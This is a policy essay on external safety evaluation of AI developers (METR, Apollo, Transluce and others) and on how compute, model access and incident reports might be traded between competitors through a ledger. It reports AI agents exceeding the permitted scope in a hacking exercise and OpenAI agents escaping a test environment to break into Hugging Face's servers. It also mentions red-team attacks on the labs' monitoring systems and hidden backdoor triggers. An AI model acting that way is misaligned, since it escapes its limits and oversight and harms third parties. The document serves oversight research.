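Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested o3 before its release. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) as well as the final candidates. OpenAI said that outside tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and acting independently for long periods.

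In return, the developer gets the findings, which sometimes include bad news. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI about problems in a hacking exercise that had begun on 25 July. The institute had asked AI agents to break into three simulated networks and told them which systems were off limits. Models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the permitted scope in 19 cases. OpenAI reports that two of these involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest the other company's models.

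OpenAI thus learned about a competitor as well as itself, although neither company had agreed to inform the other. The figures do not show which company's models were safer, because they leave out how many attempts each model made.

### METR inside Anthropic

Tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which sells external testing, concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

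Anthropic has come closest to granting that. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff were receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

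Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because the public cannot see everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can examine this information privately and publish a conclusion. Anthropic also requires evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess.

METR had already published criticism of Anthropic before it received this access. In May 2026 it found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR released both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Anthropic therefore got a better-argued report but had to correct it publicly.

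In November, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed the limits of the arrangement. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help competitors speed up their own work.

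METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's explanation suggests that the problem would be worse if a competitor did the testing. METR could see the evidence because METR would not use it to build a rival model. If Anthropic had owed OpenAI the same access, it would have had to hand over the information it removed from the published version.

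METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators similar access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the promise as a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes four organisations, each with a narrower assignment. The table compares them with METR's team at Anthropic.

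| Evaluator and host | Team or duration | What the evaluator can examine | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports, subject to redaction requests |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, internal tests and transcripts | A public report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
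| METR at OpenAI | – | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The inner workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developer wants.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing power and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish these requests and any refusals.

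The public will see only part of the results. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish anything about such models. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove other non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has different restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to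 the agreement.

Outside assessors must also give OpenAI time to fix problems before publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company issued in September. A short delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety claims are wrong.

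Critics say that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

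OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees with the critics on one point, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still considers the programme valuable because OpenAI started it voluntarily. He is less sure about Goodfire's part, which looks to him like contract work for OpenAI.

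METR has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences in similar ways. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later that year a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities. There is no sign that either company gave METR this opportunity on condition that the other would.

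### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to explain its documents and point out what is missing. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do that. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides of the dispute.

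OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers say he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also fear that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged employees from disagreeing openly.

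The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI could have a good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules even against people whose job includes talking to an evaluator. But if employees cannot tell which conversations are safe, they will probably share less than the formal agreement allows. A report of how many evaluators a company admitted, and for how many weeks, would not show whether employees were holding back.

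### Who gives what to whom

| Giver | Receiver | Resource | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each other | Access to public models with some safeguards relaxed, and test results | The same, at the same time |
| Frontier Model Forum members | Each other | Warnings about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Whatever other members choose to report |
| Government institutes | Each other | Staff time, testing methods and language skills | The combined results |
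| OpenAI | Government institutes and outside evaluators | Models before release | Findings about those models |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2026 | METR | Internal models and private information | A private report for each company |
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access | Independent assessments, which METR publishes |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Limited internal access and, for some, computing power | Findings, partly public |
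| OpenAI | Anyone | Reports of its models' misbehaviour | Nothing |

Very little of this sharing is reciprocal between developers, and none of it entitles a developer to anything from a competitor. The 2025 swap is the only case in which two developers gave each other the same kind of access. A developer that shares a warning through the Forum may receive one in return. The government institutes exchange work, but they do not compete to sell models. In the other arrangements, a developer gives an evaluator access to its models and gets back an assessment of itself.

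Competitors influence each other even when they have no claim on what the other shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access after Anthropic had done so, and both companies signed agreements with evaluators within about two months. But OpenAI's first agreements did not match the depth of access Anthropic gave, and Anthropic could not demand that they do so.

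## Could computing power and access to models be owed and repaid?

No AI developer has yet owed a competitor computing power or access to a model, so a ledger for either would first need a unit of measurement. Computing power is the easier case because companies already measure and trade it.

### A unit for computing power

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. An hour on a new accelerator gets more done than an hour on an old one, so if members counted only hours, a borrower could repay with worse chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, avoids this problem by converting all chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates, in this unit, of how much computing power the leading developers use. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presents a companion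 database of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

The same conversion would work for a debt:

```
H100-hours owed = chip-hours used x (chip's TPP / 15,800)
```

TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a set of predictions about AI, gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800. The figures in the other two rows are calculated from Epoch AI's specifications for newer Nvidia chips.

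| Chip | TPP | H100-hours per hour of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

Suppose one developer lends another 4,000 hours on GB200 chips for safety tests. The borrower then owes about 10,100 H100-hours, which it could repay with 2,667 hours on GB300 chips. If the ledger followed Eurotransplant's practice, it would record the debt once the borrower had used the hours, since the lender gives up little by making an offer.

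Even this repayment could leave the lender short. The GB300 calculates faster than the GB200 but reads its memory at the same speed, and memory speed often limits how fast a model writes its answer, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In a test limited by memory speed, the lender would get back about a third less work than it gave. The gap between the two generations is also much smaller in rental prices than in TPP. On 28 November 2026, the B300, the chip in GB300 systems, cost only 14 percent more per hour than the B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

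A chip's speed also depends on the equipment and software around it. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article by an investment firm, cites a measurement in which the same B200 chip produced 4.4 times as much text per second in a rack of 72 connected chips as in an ordinary server with eight. Programmers made an AMD chip 19 times faster at running one model within three months by improving the software.

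Epoch AI now has an index that counts memory and the connections between chips as well as raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A ledger could use such an index, or it could count finished work instead of chips. A developer that had run 50,000 test conversations for a competitor could then have 50,000 of its own run later on a model of similar size.

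### Settling in money

Eurotransplant's members have to repay organs with organs because the law forbids selling them, but computing power can be sold, so a debt of it could be repaid in money. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The debt of 10,100 H100-hours would come to about $28,000 at the transaction price or $36,000 at the advertised price. The two developers would have to agree on a price index, but this is easier than agreeing on how to compare chips.

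Competitors already pay each other for computing power on a far larger scale. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and also rents out data centres. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029. The deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, including other components. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, and by November the two customers were providing more than half of SpaceX's income, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

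Google's 110,000 chips would supply the 4,000 hours in the example in just over two minutes. A large developer that needs more computing power for safety tests can usually find it or buy it, and a payment is simpler than a debt in kind. A payment can even protect the lender against rising prices if the contract states the debt in H100-hours and the borrower pays the market price on the day it settles.

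This stops working when nobody has capacity to sell. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large the models behind the demand are. But Anthropic had evidently already run short, even though it was about to spend $1.25 billion a month on computing power. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic made peak-hour usage count more heavily against its subscribers' limits before it began renting from SpaceX in May.

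In such a shortage, a claim on a particular developer's chips would be worth more than cash. But the debtor would probably be short of chips too, so the claim would help only if the creditor's tests ran before the debtor's own work. Eurotransplant's match list gives the creditor's patients that priority automatically, whereas in a data centre the debtor's staff decide which jobs run first.

Money also doesn't help when a test has to run at a particular secure site. A developer that wants to protect its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, will not copy them to a rented data centre so that a competitor can run tests there. The tests have to run on the developer's own machines, however cheap chips are elsewhere. The developer then owes access to the model, which includes the computing power to run it.

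Computing sites can differ even without secrecy. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX rented the data centre to Anthropic after failing to make it work for Grok. The site mixed several generations of chips, and its connection to two other sites more than ten miles away was too slow. These differences matter most for training a large model across several sites. A safety test that fits in one rack would be much easier to move.

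### What became of earlier pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but OpenAI disbanded it less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

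It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short because its promise was vague. According to Quartz, one source said the company had never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The promise also referred to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, which became a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. If its capacity grew 2.5-fold in the first year, about as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024, the 20 percent and 5 percent would have become 8 percent and 2 percent of the new total.

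A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That might come close to the most lenient version of the promise, but it is far from what most people would understand by 20 percent. In 2024 Altman described the commitment as covering safety work across the whole company, so there was also a dispute over who had been promised the computing power.

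The National AI Research Resource, an American public scheme, gives researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. When its pilot began in January 2024, companies and agencies pledged very different things. Nvidia promised $30 million worth of technology over two years, according to the company's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. The NSF, the agency that leads the scheme, also lists Amazon cloud credits for at least 20 research projects and a large open dataset from the research institute AI2.

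Dollars, projects and datasets can't be added together, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made its own initial estimate of how much computing power the pilot offered. It noted that many of the resources came from systems the NSF already had. The pilot gives researchers these resources without expecting anything back, so it doesn't show whether competitors would repay each other.

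The AI Safety Fund involves competitors more directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* puts it at more than $10 million. The fund has awarded two rounds of grants to independent researchers, the second in December 2025, chosen from over 100 proposals. When the institute that first ran the fund closed, the Forum took over. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* states that the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects.

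The fund has thus done what its founders announced, although the published figures do not show how much each company paid. It was also cheap for the companies, since $10 million buys about eight hours of computing power at the rate Google pays SpaceX. The comparison with OpenAI's promise suggests that a fixed sum is more dependable than a promised share of chips, because a company cannot easily take back money it has handed over but can decide with every request whether to honour a promise.

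### Access classes as the counterpart of blood groups

Access to a model has no market price, and its value depends on what the tester is allowed to do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, testers can only ask the model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also study its inner workings. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested the model.

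*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines model access, information and time into three levels. These could serve as a ledger's access classes.

| Class | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | What the tests can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Query the model, including early versions and versions without training to refuse harmful requests | The main facts about training topics, instructions and safeguards | Find obvious weaknesses |
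| AL2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see how probable it considers each next word | Also its settings and how the developer ran its own tests | Measure abilities more accurately and bring out hidden behaviour |
| AL3 | Also view and change the model's internal states | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | Find behaviour that questions alone would miss |

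Access classes would prevent mismatched repayments, as blood groups do for livers. Some hidden flaws, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when given a secret trigger, are very hard to find by questioning the model, even for testers who know all its training data. Charnock and colleagues conclude that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". If B had let A inspect its model's internals for 100 hours, A could not repay B by letting it ask A's model ordinary questions for 1,000 hours.

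Each access level includes everything in the levels below it, so an hour of AL3 access could repay an hour of AL1, much as almost anyone can receive a group O liver. A debtor would seldom choose to repay that way, because it would be giving more than it owed. Two developers could also agree to exchange many hours of shallow access for a few hours of deep access, but there would be no good basis for setting a fixed rate that a ledger applied automatically.

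Hours are a rough unit even within one class. Software can send thousands of questions at once, so an hour means little unless the parties agree on how many questions testers may send. Four separate weeks are also less useful than four weeks in a row, because testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but a debt of 100 hours would last one tester only twelve and a half eight-hour days.

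Finer classes would make the exchange fairer but leave fewer debts that could cancel out. Five developers form ten pairs, so even three classes would require 30 separate accounts. Many would stay empty for years, like those for rare blood groups. The AL3 accounts would probably be the emptiest. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no company had tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, though Goodfire's later assignment at OpenAI includes the inner workings of models.

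### Which model counts as the next available one

A country that owes a liver can't control when the next suitable donor appears. A developer decides which models to build and when to release them, so a rule about the "next available" model would be much easier to exploit.

If a debtor could repay with access to any model on the market, the repayment would be nearly worthless. The creditor could already buy ordinary access to that model, and its weaknesses might be well known. Access to an outdated model would be worth even less, because tests of it reveal little about the risks of its successor.

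If the rule required access to the next model the debtor intends to release, before its release, the creditor could find problems in time for the debtor to fix them. But the debtor could clear its debt with a minor update and withhold the important model that followed. The model might also change so much during a 20-day test that the released version was no longer the one the creditor had examined.

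The most demanding rule would require the debtor to provide access to the strongest model it uses internally. METR obtained access to such models from four companies in its 2026 pilot. A developer would be much more reluctant to give a competitor this access, since the models reveal the developer's next products.

If creditors could decline a model and keep their claim, as they can with livers, they might wait for a better one. Models keep improving, whereas a liver is no more valuable for being accepted next year, so a competitor might save its 100 hours for the debtor's most important release. A workable rule would need an expiry date for claims and a test of whether a new model differs enough from the last one to count as repayment.

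### A ledger of three developers

Suppose A has tested B's model for 100 hours and B has tested C's for 100 hours, all in the same access class. A owes B 100 hours, and B owes C 100 hours. If the three followed Eurotransplant's liver rules, they would link the two debts, and A would owe C the 100 hours.

| | Before linking | After linking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's net position | −100 | −100 |
| B's net position | 0 | 0 |
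| C's net position | +100 | +100 |
| Tests still to come | B tests A's model, C tests B's model | C tests A's model |

As with livers, every net position stays the same. But A now has to admit C, which it never agreed to do, and C could be its closest competitor. A may have accepted B because the two sell to different customers, or because it had checked B's security and negotiated a confidentiality agreement.

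When a country owes a liver, it hardly matters to that country who receives it. The Netherlands gives up one liver whether it goes to Belgium or Germany, and the surgeons who receive it learn nothing that could harm Dutch patients. When the debt is access to a model, much of the burden on the debtor depends on who is given access. The following invented figures for that burden include the staff time and computing power needed to host a test, which are the same for every visitor.

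| Visit | Hosting | Harm from what the visitor learns | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A admits B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B admits C | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A admits C | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Without linking, the two visits place a total burden of 30 on the developers. Linking replaces them with one visit that has a burden of 70. If only hosting mattered, as it roughly does for livers, linking would have cut the burden from 20 to 10.

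Linking could discourage testing even before anyone invoked it. If A knew that any member might inherit B's claim, it would have to assume that the worst possible member would collect each debt, and might decide not to test B's model at all.

Linking also removes a test. For livers, one fewer transfer is an advantage, but the AI ledger is meant to get models tested. If C's testers would have found a flaw in B's model that A's had missed, linking would have settled the obligations and left the flaw in place. B also loses the chance to examine A's model, which it had wanted to do.

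### What a competitor learns by testing

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, even to ordinary questions. xAI did this with Anthropic's Claude for months to improve a coding model, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Anyone with a paid account could try this, so AL1 access to a released model adds little risk. Access before release adds more, because it reveals how good the next product will be and where it fails.

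Deeper access reveals how the model works. The probabilities that a model gives to possible next words can help a tester work out the model's size and parts of its design. Access to its internal states could, in the worst case, let a tester reconstruct some of the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that, leaving aside the cost, stronger access brings a tester closer to rebuilding the system. Details of how a developer selects its training data would be useful to a competitor even without the model.

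Safety tests also uncover ways around a model's safeguards, which could help criminals if they leaked. Each additional tester adds people, accounts and machines that could leak information or be attacked. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers accounts that expire, recording what testers do, and requiring them to work on site. Charnock and colleagues expect such measures to deal with most of the danger from AL2 access. But their argument is about outside evaluators, and a competitor has a stronger motive to use what it sees.

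A transplanted liver stays with one patient, but no safeguard can make C's engineers forget what they learned about A's model. C could use that knowledge long after the debt was settled, and could pass it on. C also takes a risk, because if its testers work on A's servers, A can record their questions and train its next model to pass those particular tests.

### Debts that nobody may link

The simplest remedy is to forbid linking. A would then owe access only to B, on the terms the two had negotiated. Commercial contracts often similarly bar either side from transferring a claim without consent.

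The ban could exempt some kinds of netting. If C also owed A 100 hours, the three debts would form a circle, and the developers could cancel them all without anyone admitting a stranger. Two developers that owed each other the same amount could also cancel their debts. In either case each developer would give up a test, so the ledger should cancel debts only if everyone involved agrees.

Chains of debt would remain a problem. B would have to host C while waiting for A to repay it, and if A stopped developing models, B would have given 100 hours for nothing. Over time, some developers would build up claims they did not want to use. The American kidney network had similar trouble with declined repayments.

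A running balance like Eurotransplant's kidney system would not solve the problem. A developer with a deficit would owe no particular member, but it would still have to give access to some member with a surplus, possibly its closest competitor. Unlinked debts therefore suit small groups whose members are willing to test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2025, and they suit them mostly at AL1.

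### One evaluator that receives the access for everyone

The developers could instead give access to a single outside evaluator, E, which carries out all the tests and shares its findings with all three. Suppose B and C have each given E 100 hours, and A has given none. A then owes 100 hours, as it did after linking, but it knows from the start that E will be the visitor. Because every debt is owed to E, nobody has to reassign one.

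Using a common evaluator also requires fewer agreements. Five developers would need ten agreements to test each other directly, one for each pair, but only five to work through the evaluator. Direct exchange between competitors may also raise concerns under competition law, which an intermediary could reduce.

The developers would lose some of the variety that made the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic useful. B could still write tests for E to run on A's model. A could probably record the questions, but B would receive only the scores.

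Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluator staff who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A single break-in at E could also expose all three developers. Separate teams for each developer would limit both risks, but they would cost more and make it harder to compare models.

The main weakness is that developers may get little in return for giving access. A liver sent to repay a debt can save a patient in the creditor country, but the more carefully E protects A's secrets, the less B and C get for the access they gave. They may receive only a short report on A's model, with the most informative evidence missing, as in METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. If E publishes its findings, A can read about the other models without contributing, and the ledger would record A's debt but give A no reason to repay it.

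## Could reports of AI incidents be exchanged on a balance?

A developer that shares an incident report still has the report, unlike a country that sends a liver abroad. The developer loses only secrecy, because the recipients learn that its model failed, possibly before customers, journalists or courts do.

A ledger of reports would therefore have no supply to protect. When a country's patients lose priority for a kidney, another patient gets it, but withholding warnings from a developer in deficit would not give anyone else more warnings. It would also leave the developer's users exposed to flaws that its competitors had already fixed.

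The number of reports is also hard to interpret by itself. Suppose developer A files 40 reports in a year and developer B files 10. A may be more honest, its models may have more users, or its models may be less safe. Dividing by hours of use corrects for the number of users, but a higher rate could still come from either honesty or carelessness.

### If every report earns a credit

Suppose developers A and B each have ten incidents in a year, nine ordinary and one severe. Every report earns the developer a credit worth 1 and takes staff time worth 0.2. Disclosing the severe incident also loses the developer 30 in customers and reputation. A reports each incident once. The table shows B's results if it starts by doing the same and then adds one trick at a time.

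| What B does | Reports | Credits minus staff time | Loss from disclosure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports each incident once | 10 | 8 | 30 | −22 |
| Adds 15 trivial reports | 25 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Also splits three ordinary incidents into four reports each | 34 | 27.2 | 30 | −2.8 |
| Also withholds the severe incident | 33 | 26.4 | 0 | +26.4 |

Every step would improve B's balance. A would end the year owing B 23 reports, although B had told A less. A's staff would also have to read 33 reports to learn about nine real incidents.

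B saves the most by withholding the severe incident, and gives up only one credit. The group could offer more credits for severe incidents, but the reward would have to exceed the loss of 30. At 40 credits, a developer would gain almost 10 each time its model did serious harm. Developers would also gain by exaggerating minor incidents, as liver centres reportedly exaggerated their patients' urgency.

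### If useful reports earn more

Scoring reports by their usefulness would remove some of these problems. Suppose the group has five members, and a report earns one credit for each other member that fixes something because of it. B's trivial reports would earn nothing. B would also gain nothing by splitting a report into four, because the parts would lead to the same fixes as the complete report. But the severe report could earn at most four credits, so B would still withhold it, and no scoring rule can penalise B for withholding a report that nobody else knows about.

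The score would also undervalue some serious incidents. A trick that defeats every developer's safeguards could earn all four credits, while a more dangerous failure caused by B's own training method might earn none because the other members don't use that method. Sometimes a report's value would become clear only months later, when another model started to behave the same way.

Somebody would also have to score the reports. If the recipients did, each would have a reason to score low, since every credit for B would leave the others further behind. To give credit, a recipient would also have to admit that its own model had the same flaw. Two members could also agree to score each other generously. An outside evaluator would be more neutral, but would need to see both the report and the other members' fixes. Using several evaluators would make the scores depend less on one judgement, but more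 people would see sensitive information.

Automatic scoring is more practical for technical data. *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out an algorithm for rating signs of cyberattacks that organisations share through the agency's exchange. Whether a web address belongs to an attacker is a yes-or-no question, and other organisations may have seen the same address. But an AI incident report often has to explain why a model behaved as it did, which even the developer may not know.

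Evaluators with access to a developer's records could measure honesty more directly. If they found 20 incidents in a sample of those records and the developer had reported 15 of them, its reporting rate would be 75 percent. Having more incidents would not improve that rate, but the check would miss incidents the developer had never recorded.

### How competing security companies share

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit group of competing cybersecurity companies, already scores what its members share. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started it in 2014 with a handshake agreement, according to *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* (Whitbey, 2026). It became a formal organisation in 2017 and was still operating in 2026.

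The Cyber Threat Alliance sets a minimum for sharing and keeps no balance between members, so a company that shares enough gets access to the shared data and owes nothing to any particular competitor. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* describes the rule as it stood in 2017, when members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A new technical trace of an attack, such as a malicious file, was worth 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the likely attacker, was worth 10. A member that sent only traces without context needed 2,000 new ones a day, while 286 were enough if each came with three pieces of context.

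The period has apparently changed since then, because SOCRadar, an affiliate member, describes a weekly minimum, but the principle is the same. In Palo Alto Networks' *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), Michael Sikorski, a member of the alliance's board, explains that companies earn points for sharing, which let them "stay in the club". They cannot pay to avoid the requirement, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone*.

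Jenkins, who worked for the alliance, reports in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it* that the scheme produces more than 3.5 million signs of attacks a month, with their context. Most accounts of the alliance's success come from its staff and members. Nobody has published a comparison with how much members would share without the minimum.

In *Stop the flood*, a talk for the alliance's September 2025 summit, Kim and Hur warned that too much emphasis on quantity could weaken members' defences. They proposed scoring contributions by quality and trustworthiness instead. Their concern fits the example of A and B, although the summary of their talk gives no figures for padding. The alliance's rules limit the problem somewhat by rewarding members for adding context and sharing promptly, and by naming the company behind each contribution.

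One of the alliance's most useful exchanges would have been hard to score, because each company's contribution was that it had found nothing. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, researchers first assumed that it arrived by email. On a call the alliance organised, its members realised that none of them had seen such an email, so they began looking for another route.

AI developers could copy the minimum, but they would be sharing more sensitive information. The alliance's members mainly report what outside attackers do. They don't discuss their own products, prices or customers, and the alliance discourages them from sharing details about victims. Daniel (2025), who heads the alliance, argues in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that security companies can share raw data and still compete, because they compete on what they do with it. This is a good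 argument for sharing malicious web addresses, but an AI incident report is often about the developer's own product.

The alliance's policy on flaws in members' products is a closer parallel. A member that plans to publish research on how attackers exploit a competitor's flaw must tell the competitor first, but the competitor cannot veto publication. The member must also avoid sensationalism and not treat the flaw as a sales opportunity. AI developers would need a similar rule, since few would report their failures to competitors that might use those failures in advertisements.

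### Free riding when sharing is voluntary

Economic models predict that companies will share too little if nothing rewards them for it. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled companies that could share information about computer security. Each company had a reason to use the others' information while withholding its own. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found in a 2005 model that sharing can be more valuable in more competitive industries. This gives some hope for sharing among AI developers, but neither model tests how real companies behave.

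Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to CISA's exchange, although many more received its data. Free riding is one possible explanation, but organisations may also have feared legal trouble or lacked staff for the work. Daniel said in the 2025 podcast that sharing is usually someone's fifth or sixth priority.

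Some exchanges keep regulators out to make members more comfortable. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* bar regulators and supervisors from the channels of an American exchange for financial companies. The ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* similarly excludes authorities acting as regulators from a European exchange. Members can presumably speak more freely when the people who might fine them are not listening. But the exchange then has no authority backing it if a member hides an incident.

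### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

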